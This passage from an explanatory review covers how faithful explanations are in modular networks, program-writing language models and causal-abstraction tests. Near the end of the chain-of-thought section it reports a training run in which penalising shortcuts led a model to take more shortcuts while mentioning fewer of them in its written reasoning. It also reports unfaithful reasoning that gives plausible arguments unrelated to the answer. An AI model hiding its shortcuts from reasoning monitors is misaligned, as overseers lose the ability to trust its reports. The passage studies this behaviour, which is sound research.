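The version trained with programs for 4,000 questions had the highest error of all, so supplying programs alone did not make the modules do their jobs. The error fell when the researchers also supplied the outputs of the modules that find numbers and dates, which they could extract with simple rules. It fell even for modules without this supervision, and the answer score rose slightly.

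Leaving out a needed module also causes problems. Without a module for finding the largest number, for example, the `find` module must pick out the longest touchdown by itself when a question asks about it. Subramanian and colleagues report that removing the sorting and comparison modules raised the error to 8.4, apparently from 6.5 in the best version.

The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of questions. If they did, developers would want them for accuracy alone. In one test on DROP, networks trained on questions about maximums had to answer questions about minimums, and supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But on NLVR2, when the test sentences needed longer programs or new combinations of modules, the least faithful version tended to do best.

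### Right answers from wrong concepts

Replacing flexible modules with fixed formulas does not entirely remove the problem. Suppose a network labels two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and a correct, fixed program then reports whether the labels match. If training supplies only the final answers, the network might learn to call every 0 a "1" and every 1 a "0", because swapping the labels doesn't change whether they match.

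| True digits | Correct answer | Digits as the network labels them | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Match | 1, 1 | Match |
| 0, 1 | No match | 1, 0 | No match |
| 1, 0 | No match | 0, 1 | No match |
| 1, 1 | Match | 0, 0 | Match |

Every answer is right even though every concept is wrong. More examples would not help, because the table already contains every combination. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. Unlike in the NLVR2 failures, no module has taken over another's work. The program correctly processes the labels it receives, so changing a label has the effect that the program implies. The explanation is therefore causally faithful, but it is still false because the labels name the wrong concepts.

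A different question can remove the ambiguity. If the program reported the sum of the digits, the flipped network would answer 2 for a pair of zeros, and training would correct it. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wang and colleagues that covers cases like this, where one network reads each digit separately and pairs of identical digits give different answers. For two digits, the error rate for concepts is then at most proportional to the square root of the error rate for answers. The concepts could still be wrong far more often than the answers, since the square root of a 1% error rate is 10%.

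Shortcuts are more serious when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system with a rule to stop for pedestrians or red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should, although its explanation may cite a red light when a pedestrian was crossing. If a developer puts the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

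A network can also satisfy a rule by never triggering its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a rule "if P, then Q". A network that never reports P always obeys this rule and never has to learn what Q means. For example, an email filter could satisfy the rule "if an email asks for a password, it is fraudulent" by never detecting requests for passwords.

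### Finding shortcuts before and after training

Accuracy on the task cannot reveal a shortcut, but if developers know the program and which combinations of concepts occur in the data, they can look for shortcuts before they train anything. Marconato and colleagues count the relabellings α that would leave every training answer unchanged:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the data] − 1

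Here *g* is a combination of true concepts, β is the program, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct labelling from the count.

In the digit-matching task, a network that reads each digit separately can relabel the digits in four ways: keep the labels, flip them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The last two make every pair match, so they fail if the data include a pair that doesn't, and the flip is then the only shortcut. If the data contained only matching pairs, all four would pass and there would be three shortcuts. A network that reads both digits at once can relabel each of the four pairs independently. Each pair has two labellings that give the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 relabellings pass, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

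Realistic tasks have far too many relabellings to list. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that turns the problem into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether exactly one labelling fits. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the symmetry between 0 and 1 in the matching task.

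After training, the most reliable check is to compare the concepts with human labels. Without labels, developers can train several networks and see whether their concepts agree. In the matching task, some networks would probably learn the flip and others would not, so disagreement would expose the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut. A method called bears therefore trains 5 to 10 networks with a penalty that pushes them towards different solutions, then averages their predictions. The average is highly confident only about the concepts they still agree on.

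A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. For the digits 1 and 0, it should give a probability of 50% to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1", since both fit the training answers. But a network that predicts each digit separately would give 25% to each of the four possible pairs, including "1, 1" and "0, 0", which imply the wrong answer. The encoder that could not rule out an animal with both fur and scales had the same problem. A recent method called NeSyDM avoids it by using a diffusion model to fill in the concepts one after another.

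### Preventing shortcuts

Labelling some concepts is the most direct remedy. In the matching task, a single labelled digit could rule out the flip if the network reads each digit separately and consistently. But in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for all possible combinations of concepts.

More varied questions can also rule out some shortcuts. Suppose a network learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 prevents this, because the first new sum determines the 5 and the remaining sums then determine the other digits. But it is easy to misjudge which questions are enough. In the two-example case, a network that swaps 4 and 5 would get both the sum and the product right, although Marconato and colleagues write that asking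 for both would rule out every shortcut.

This may also help explain why NS-CL learned its concepts so well. The answer to many CLEVR questions, such as "What colour is the cube?", is the name of a concept, so a network that swapped red and green would often be wrong. If all the questions had asked whether two objects have the same colour, a network could have swapped the colour names in any consistent way and still answered correctly.

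Other methods need no extra labels but stop only some shortcuts. One makes the network reconstruct the picture from its concepts. This discourages it from giving two different digits the same label, but a flipped label is as useful for reconstruction as a correct one. Marconato and colleagues list four strategies, including concept labels, that researchers have tested on a dataset of real driving scenes, and none of them removed all the shortcuts.

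The problem grows when the network has to learn the rules as well as the concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does. Without concept labels, such a model can reach the right answers through wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. Concept labels help the model learn the intended concepts but do not guarantee that it learns the intended rules.

### Comparison with general-purpose vision-language models

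A general-purpose vision-language model can answer questions about a picture without special modules or training for the task. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) compared one such model, InternVL2.5, with modular systems on CLEVR. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| System | Trained on CLEVR | All questions | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo (modular) | Yes | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| LEFT (modular) | Yes | 99.5 | 99.0 |
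| NePTune (InternVL2.5 inside a program) | No | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | No | 90.3 | 74.6 |

The trained systems perform clearly better, but on a dataset that suits them and that they were trained on. Photographs are less likely to give them such an advantage. The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) reports that a neuro-symbolic system from 2019 scored 63.2% on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, and that the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.5 scored 63.3% in 2023.

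General-purpose models can also replace just the part of a modular system that recognises concepts. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. Specially trained networks did better than prompted general-purpose models at identifying leaves, by 31 percentage points, and at two tasks with handwritten digits and formulas. The prompted models did better by 15 points on CLEVR and by 39 points at working out family relationships from text. The CLEVR result is compatible with Kamali and Kordjamshidi's because the two comparisons used different trained systems.

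Stein and colleagues then looked at questions that a trained system called Scallop got right and a prompted model got wrong. Scallop had identified the correct concepts in only 14% of these cases on CLEVR, 16% on leaves, where people judged the concepts, and none on family relationships. Much of its advantage over the prompted model therefore came from wrong concepts that happened to produce the right answer. In one picture, Scallop called a large sphere small, but the program never used that sphere's size. Because these cases were selected, they don't show how often Scallop was right for the wrong reasons overall.

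The models in these comparisons are now old, and the strongest current ones count much better. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots a model can count exactly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20 and 7 for GPT-5 mini, but about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CLEVR scenes have at most ten objects, so counting alone should no longer limit the best general-purpose models on them. Accuracy is therefore becoming a weaker reason to build a system out of modules, and the remaining reason is the prospect of steps that people can check. General-purpose models can write out their steps too, but when Gemini 3.7 Flash did so before answering, its limit fell from about 150 dots to 80. It therefore probably uses a different procedure when it answers directly.

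## What is explained when a language model writes a program and runs it?

The modular networks in the previous section had to learn from correct programs or discover their own. A language model trained on a large amount of computer code can skip that stage. It reads a question and a list of tools, then writes a short program. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and returns the answer. Some of the tools do arithmetic, and others are neural networks.

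### Tracing one program

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) answers questions about pictures by having Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, write a program and then running it. The prompt given to Codex contains a list of Python functions, a description of each and some examples of their use, but not the picture or the code inside the functions.

One of their pictures shows some children and some muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Here is a simplified version of the program with its intermediate values.

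| Line of code | Value |
|---|---|
| `muffins = find("muffin")` | 8 boxes |
| `kids = find("kid")` | 2 boxes |
| `answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)` | 4 |

The `find` function calls GLIP, a neural network that draws boxes around objects. `len` counts the boxes, and `//` divides and drops any remainder.

Given this program and these boxes, the answer must be 4. A reader can also predict that six muffins would give 3. The trace therefore meets the agreement condition from the first section exactly. Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", and they are right about this part of the process.

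The guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside GLIP, which may have boxed a bread roll or missed a muffin. A correct answer doesn't rule out such errors. If the picture contained nine muffins and GLIP missed one, the answer would still be right, because 8 // 2 and 9 // 2 are both 4.

The trace also doesn't explain why Codex wrote this program. In the program, "fair" means equal shares of whole muffins for every child. A reader can see that choice in the code and disagree with it, but can't see what led to it. Running the program doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer this way either, because the single line `answer = 4` would run just as reliably and give the same output.

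### VisProg and ViperGPT

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced a similar system, VisProg, a few months earlier. GPT-3 writes VisProg's programs by imitating about 20 examples written by people. Each line of a program names one of 20 modules, its inputs and a variable for its output. VisProg also saves a picture or text for every step, so a user can see which part of a photograph each module worked on.

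Neither system needed training of its own. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of a single vision model that their programs call.

| System and task | With programs | Vision model alone |
|---|---|---|
| VisProg, questions about photographs (GQA) | 50.5 | 47.8 |
| ViperGPT, GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 |
| ViperGPT, questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| ViperGPT, finding a described object (RefCOCO) | 72.0 | 55.0 |

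The two GQA results are not comparable, because Gupta and Kembhavi used only a subset of the questions. VisProg also reached 50.5% by running five times per question, with different examples each time, and taking a majority vote on the answer. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, barely better than the vision model. Voting makes the explanation less clear, because several different programs may produce the winning answer.

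Gupta and Kembhavi looked for faults by reading about 100 traces for each task. On GQA, the most common cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the questions. On NLVR2, the set of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, the main weakness was the model that answers questions about each picture. They estimate that a better model could raise accuracy by up to 24%.

They also rewrote instructions after seeing where a program had failed. For example, they replaced "item" with "kitchen appliance", which the object detector handled better, and "CEO of IBM" with "most recent CEO of IBM". The F1 score for labelling people and objects rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy at editing pictures rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. This is encouraging, but no control group rewrote failed instructions without looking at the traces, so some of the improvement might have come from rewriting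 alone.

Surís and colleagues tested their modules by replacing one function at a time with a version that returns no information, such as a `find` that always returns the whole picture, and measuring how far performance fell. If replacing a module makes no difference, the module is probably not useful. In their test on finding described objects, the vision modules and the ordinary Python operations mattered about equally.

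Later systems have kept the format but replaced some components. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) keeps VisProg's modules but has DeepSeek-V3 write the programs. It also adds training, starting with programs that make one call to a vision model and building up to programs that make four. Training may improve accuracy, but the modules' behavior could then depart from what their names describe, as it did in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues.

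### How much of the performance comes from the modules?

One of ViperGPT's modules, BLIP-2, can answer questions about pictures by itself. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) examines how much the rest of the system adds. Surís and colleagues had chosen a different set of modules for each task. When Khandelwal and colleagues supplied the full set every time, ViperGPT's average advantage over BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA fell from 8.7 percentage points to −0.8. The original gain therefore seems to have come from people choosing the right modules for each task, and not from the programs alone.

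They then removed modules. The table averages the results over four sets of questions with free-form answers. "Exact wording" uses each dataset's usual scoring, which requires a match with recorded answers. "Meaning" has a language model judge whether the answer is right, so that "riding a horse" can match "horseback riding".

| System | Meaning | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 59.7 | 43.8 |
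| ViperGPT, all modules | 58.8 | 45.7 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 49.1 | 22.4 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 56.0 | 44.4 |
| Follow-up questions in plain English, with BLIP-2 | 51.5 | 39.0 |

With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its score for meaning. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 accounts for most of ViperGPT's performance, and note that these programs often just pass it the whole question. The trace is then a single line that accurately records the question and the answer but explains almost nothing about how BLIP-2 reached it.

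The result without BLIP-2 is harder to interpret because it depends on how answers are scored. ViperGPT kept 84% of its score when a language model judged the answers, but only about half when they were scored by exact wording. Khandelwal and colleagues emphasise the 84%, which they take as a sign that other modules can make up for BLIP-2's absence. They prefer the language-model judge because it was right in 93% of the cases they checked where the two methods disagreed. Those checks did not include the version without BLIP-2, so the judge may have been too generous to vague answers.

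In the last row, a language model asks BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time instead of writing code, then gives a final answer. This did somewhat worse than code on free-form answers but better on multiple choice, where it scored 64.6% on school science questions compared with 47.7% for ViperGPT with only BLIP-2. Breaking a question into steps can therefore help even without a program. However, the language model produces the final answer from the earlier replies, and no interpreter guarantees that the answer follows from them.

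### Programs for questions in text

The same approach works for questions without pictures. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used Codex to write Python for school mathematics problems and other reasoning tasks. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) developed a similar method explicitly to make explanations faithful. A language model first translates the question into code with comments, and a fixed program then runs the code to solve the problem. Depending on the task, the code may be in Python, the logic language Datalog or a language for planning a robot's actions.

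In one example, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than twice as long. When Codex reasoned in ordinary text, it wrote `2 * 2 + 40 = 80 + 40 = 120` and answered 120 minutes. When it wrote code, it set `minutes_rob` to `2 * 60`, which is 120, and `minutes_royce` to `minutes_rob * 2 + 40`, which gives the correct answer of 280 minutes.

The table shows Codex's percentage accuracy with three ways of answering. "Written reasoning" means chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its steps in ordinary language before the answer.

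| Task | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 51.3 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships | 42.0 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Kitchen tasks for a robot | 82.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Multi-step general knowledge (StrategyQA) | 63.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Programs helped most when problems required calculation. When Gao, Madaan and colleagues put numbers of up to seven digits into the GSM8K problems, programs still solved 61.2%, while written reasoning solved 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written steps were nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so most failures came from arithmetic. StrategyQA, by contrast, mainly tests knowledge of facts, which an interpreter cannot supply. Codex also made many syntax errors in Datalog.

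These experiments used a model that is long out of date, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest. With GPT-4, Lyu and colleagues already passed 95% on four of their five mathematics datasets. In Kamali and Kordjamshidi's more recent comparison on CLEVR, a program still helped a general-purpose model, mostly with counting.

The older experiments are good evidence that the interpreter was necessary. Gao, Madaan and colleagues had Codex write the same kind of code but work out the result itself. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only slightly above its score when it answered directly. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar drop of 50.8 points. On most of these problems, Codex could not have produced the right answer before the program ran.

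### Why written reasoning gives a weaker guarantee

A step in a program affects the answer through rules that anyone can check, whereas a sentence in written reasoning affects it only through the language model, which may not use the sentence. In an example from Lyu and colleagues about a boy who sells toy sets to buy video games, the written reasoning arrives at $200 as the amount he must have had, but the next sentence gives the answer as 0, with no step connecting the two. A program that had calculated 200 would need a line that turned it into 0 to give the same answer.

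Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by adding mistakes to a model's written steps, or paraphrasing them, and checking whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on the written steps in some tasks and largely ignored them in others. On most tasks, the larger models' reasoning was less faithful.

More recent models write much longer reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that study tested only one type of misleading hint on one benchmark. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, using pairs of questions with opposite meanings, such as a comparison of two places and the same comparison with the places swapped. Sometimes a model gave the same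 answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. Both answers cannot be right, so something other than the stated argument must have influenced at least one. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

Training can also widen the gap between the written reasoning and what the model does. In October 2026, Google published a detailed safety report alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's account of a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned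 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the change. At the end of the penalized run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still somewhat useful. But anyone who judged that run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was probably taking more.

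Some of the text in a program has the same weakness. The interpreter ignores comments, and Lyu and colleagues did not require them to match the code. Variable names don't affect the calculation either. If Codex had used `minutes_rob` for Royce's time and Royce's variable name for Rob's, the result could still have been right. But names do affect how well a model writes code. In one test by Gao, Madaan and colleagues, replacing meaningful names with single letters lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%. For a reader, a variable name is a label in the sense of the first section, and it can be wrong even when every value in the trace is right.

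Many systems also let the model reason in ordinary text before it writes the program. That text may be the only account of why the model chose this program, but it deserves no more trust than other written reasoning. Madsen and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim faithfulness only for problem solving, describing translation as "still opaque".

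### Judgements hidden in constants

Some programs calculate very little. In an example from Gao, Madaan and colleagues, the task is to count the vegetables in a list of furniture, kitchen appliances and food. The program contains a table with two potatoes, one cauliflower and so on, and adds up the numbers. The addition is transparent, but the language model had already identified the vegetables when it filled in the table.

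The decision is easy to check in the potato example but harder to check in the team-allocation problems of *MuSR* (2023), a set of reasoning puzzles written as stories. In these problems, the model is prompted to read a story, score each person's skill at two tasks, score how well each pair works together and add up the scores for every possible team. Nearly everything a reader might dispute is in the scores, and the trace contains no reasons for them.

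A program for the email filter could look like this:

| Line of code | Value |
|---|---|
| `time_pressure = 0.9` | 0.9 |
| `attachment = 0.8` | 0.8 |
| `score = 2.0 * time_pressure + 1.5 * attachment - 1.5` | 1.5 |
| `answer = "fraudulent" if score > 0 else "legitimate"` | "fraudulent" |

The program resembles a concept bottleneck, but the language model wrote the 0.9 and the 0.8 directly, without an encoder to compute them. If the model had already classified the email as fraudulent, it could have generated numbers to fit that answer, and the trace would look the same. It could also use different weights for each email, whereas a concept bottleneck uses the same weights every time.

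Running the program on a different email is a partial test. A program that extracts the sender's address and compares it with the bank's domain can return a different result for the new email. The program above would call every email fraudulent, because the model wrote its judgement of one particular email into the code. That judgement may still be right, but the program only records the model's conclusion, not the method that produced it.

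The risk depends on what information the model has when it writes the code. In VisProg and ViperGPT, the model writes the program without access to the image, so any answer it puts in the program is a guess based on the question. Khandelwal and colleagues note that ViperGPT's programs can return a fixed piece of text. In text problems, the model has all the information it needs to answer. Codex was too weak to answer most mathematics problems directly, but newer models can solve many more without writing out any steps. They could in effect reach the answer before writing the program, and the interpreter would then contribute much less than it did for Codex.

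### Errors that a reader can and cannot catch

Crashes are the easiest errors to notice. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, ViperGPT's programs crashed on 1% to 4% of questions with free-form answers, 12% of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes and 18% of school science questions. Anyone who can read the code can see a wrong operation, such as adding minutes to hours. Users can also catch a tool's mistake if they can compare its output with the input, as when the tool draws a box around the wrong object.

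Missing facts are harder to spot. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, together with the fact that Harry read *Walden*. In logical notation, these might become:

Person(*x*) ∧ Book(*y*) ∧ Read(*x*, *y*) → GainsKnowledge(*x*)

Read(Harry, Walden)

A logic solver returns "uncertain" because it cannot conclude that Harry gains knowledge when nothing states that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. The translation looks complete because both lines are correct and a human reader fills in the missing facts without noticing.

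*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a system of this type, states that its reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. This combines two separate properties, whether the answer follows from the formulation and whether the formulation matches the question. The answer "uncertain" follows faithfully from the two lines, but the lines leave something out and so don't match the original question. Checking the solver cannot detect that mismatch.

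A common remedy, described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is to translate the question several times and take the most frequent answer. This helps with random slips but not with recurring misunderstandings. The reference answers in *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of difficult logic problems in Chinese, were produced using independent translations by two models, several rounds of auditing, and review by human experts. The paper warns that some may still be wrong, because both models can misread a sentence in the same way.

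Lyu and colleagues took such programs that had reached the right answer and asked crowd workers whether the steps were right too. The workers approved more than 90% of the programs for mathematics, sports and robot tasks, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. Questions in StrategyQA have only two possible answers, so bad reasoning often leads to the right one. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but it relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

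The workers also rejected some correct programs. Lyu and colleagues reviewed the objections and found that workers were mistaken in 8.3% of those about StrategyQA, 41.7% of those about dates and all of those about family relationships. Some workers wrongly thought that the code misused a Python library for dates, and others objected because they knew a better way to solve the problem. The study did not include programs with wrong answers, so it does not show how often a reader would notice the fault in such a program.

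## Can readable subroutines be found or trained inside a language model?

The programs in the previous section run outside the language model, so they do not show how the model itself computes. A trained transformer may contain something like subroutines of its own, such as a few layers that add two numbers and pass on the result. Researchers can test for a suspected subroutine by writing it down as a program and checking whether the network behaves as the program would.

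### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location L in its hidden states, and then adds *z*. A tester runs the network on one input, replaces the contents of L with what the network stored there for a second input, and lets it finish. This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6), the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right.

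An answer of 12 doesn't show which two numbers were replaced. Every number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Taking L from a different input, such as (7, 0, 5), would give a different answer for each pair.

| What L stores | Answer with L from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with L from (7, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 10 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 6 |
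| *x* + *z* | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Testers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the program's answer. If every swap at L and every swap at the location that holds *z* gives the program's answer, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Changing a variable in the program then has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. This is the agreement condition from the first section, applied to a program with several steps.

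The test is stricter than a probe, which might detect *z* at L even if the network never uses that information. Real networks rarely pass it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues applied it to a model based on BERT, an early transformer. The model got 88% of a set of difficult logic questions right, and they found a partial match with the program behind the questions. A simpler network that got 46% right showed no such structure. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests the three-number sum on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the model might have added none of the numbers yet, any two of them, or all three. The paper uses this task to illustrate the problem of programs that fit a network only partly.

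### Alpaca and the price limits

A network may spread an intermediate result over many neurons, in which case swapping individual neurons would miss it. Distributed alignment search looks for directions in the hidden space instead. If **v** is a direction of length 1, **h** the hidden state for the first input and **h**′ the one for the second, the swap produces

**h**_new = **h** + (**v** · **h**′ − **v** · **h**) **v**

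Suppose **v** is (0.6, 0.8), **h** is (5, 0) and **h**′ is (5, 7.5). The dot products with **v** are 3 and 9, which could represent the sums 1 + 2 and 4 + 5. The new state is (8.6, 4.8), which has a dot product of 9 with **v** and keeps everything else from the first input. The search adjusts **v**, or a set of several directions, until as many swaps as possible give the program's answer.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters that is now long out of date. Alpaca's task was to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. The paper compared four programs that would solve the task. In the table, "random directions" gives the approximate score without a search.

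| Intermediate result in the program | Best score | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A swap can distinguish these programs even when both inputs have the same answer. Suppose one prompt asks whether $1.50 is between $2 and $7, and another asks whether $9 is between $3 and $8. Both answers are no. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower limit, copying that result from the second prompt to the first should change the answer to yes, because $1.50 now counts as above the lower limit and is still below $7. If Alpaca stores the pair of limits, copying them should leave the answer as no, because $1.50 is not between $3 and $8 either.

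The search was trained to make such swaps succeed, so high scores alone could mean that it had found a trick. To check this, Wu, Geiger and colleagues found directions with one pair of limits and tested them with another, and the score stayed at about 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On a similar model with random weights, the search scored up to 0.69, barely more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to zero on all the robustness checks.

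This is fairly good evidence that Alpaca compared the price with the limits, but it does not show how Alpaca made either comparison. As Wu, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, the method can support only programs that someone thought to test, and even a perfect score would not show that the program is the only correct one.

### Can any network match any program?

Distributed alignment search assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that if any reversible mapping between hidden states and program variables is allowed, every program for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

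- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
- Every layer has some hidden state that would lead to each possible output.
- The order of the layers can accommodate the order of the program's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. They accept that the third can fail in theory but note that language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

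The three-number sum shows why the result is plausible. Since every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the numbers from the state, whatever the network does with them. It can then compute *x* + *y* and put the sum in one part of its output and everything else in another. If a swap combines a sum of 9 from one input with a *z* of 3 from the other, the reverse mapping only has to produce a hidden state from which the network answers 12. The mapping has done the addition, so the test does not show how the network adds.

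Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed the problem in experiments. They gave Pythia, a family of small language models, sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The program's intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as the mapping, the program matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were still random. It also matched fully trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well.

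The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists. Learning one from limited examples is harder, and the mappings that Sutter, Minder and colleagues learned scored low on names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues did with Alpaca, can therefore catch some false matches.

Another reply is to keep restricting the search to linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. They find this intuitively reassuring but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical defence of the method, adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable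 non-linearly. But small recurrent networks sometimes do store information non-linearly, so a linear search could miss a real subroutine.

### False matches along straight directions

The linear restriction is a weaker safeguard than it seemed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a single direction can make a network appear to follow a rule it does not follow.

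Suppose a language model's hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is −3 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 3 if it is a woman. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The later layers ignore the first number and output "is" if the second is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

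A tester now proposes the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are". A search could find the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two numbers. Swapping the woman's value along this direction into the man's sentence changes (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model writes "are". The opposite swap changes (3, −1) to (0, −4), and the model writes "is". Every swap between a man and a woman matches the rule, although gender never influences the verb when the model runs normally. The swap itself moves information from a number the model doesn't use to one it does. In this simple case, a swap between two sentences about women would reveal the mistake, because the model would still write "is" although the rule predicts "are".

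Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and trained models often have both. Using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found parasite features in real models on two tasks, verb agreement and adding two-digit numbers.

This weakens the evidence from robustness checks too. A mapping that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones, but a parasite feature may carry over to new sentences as long as the model still has both directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching a program under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. An explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing a variable that the model does not normally use, and so meet the first section's agreement condition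 without meeting nativeness.

### Many explanations for one small network

Several incompatible explanations can also fit a network equally well without any exotic mapping. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was so small that they could list every possible circuit, meaning any part of it that might compute XOR alone.

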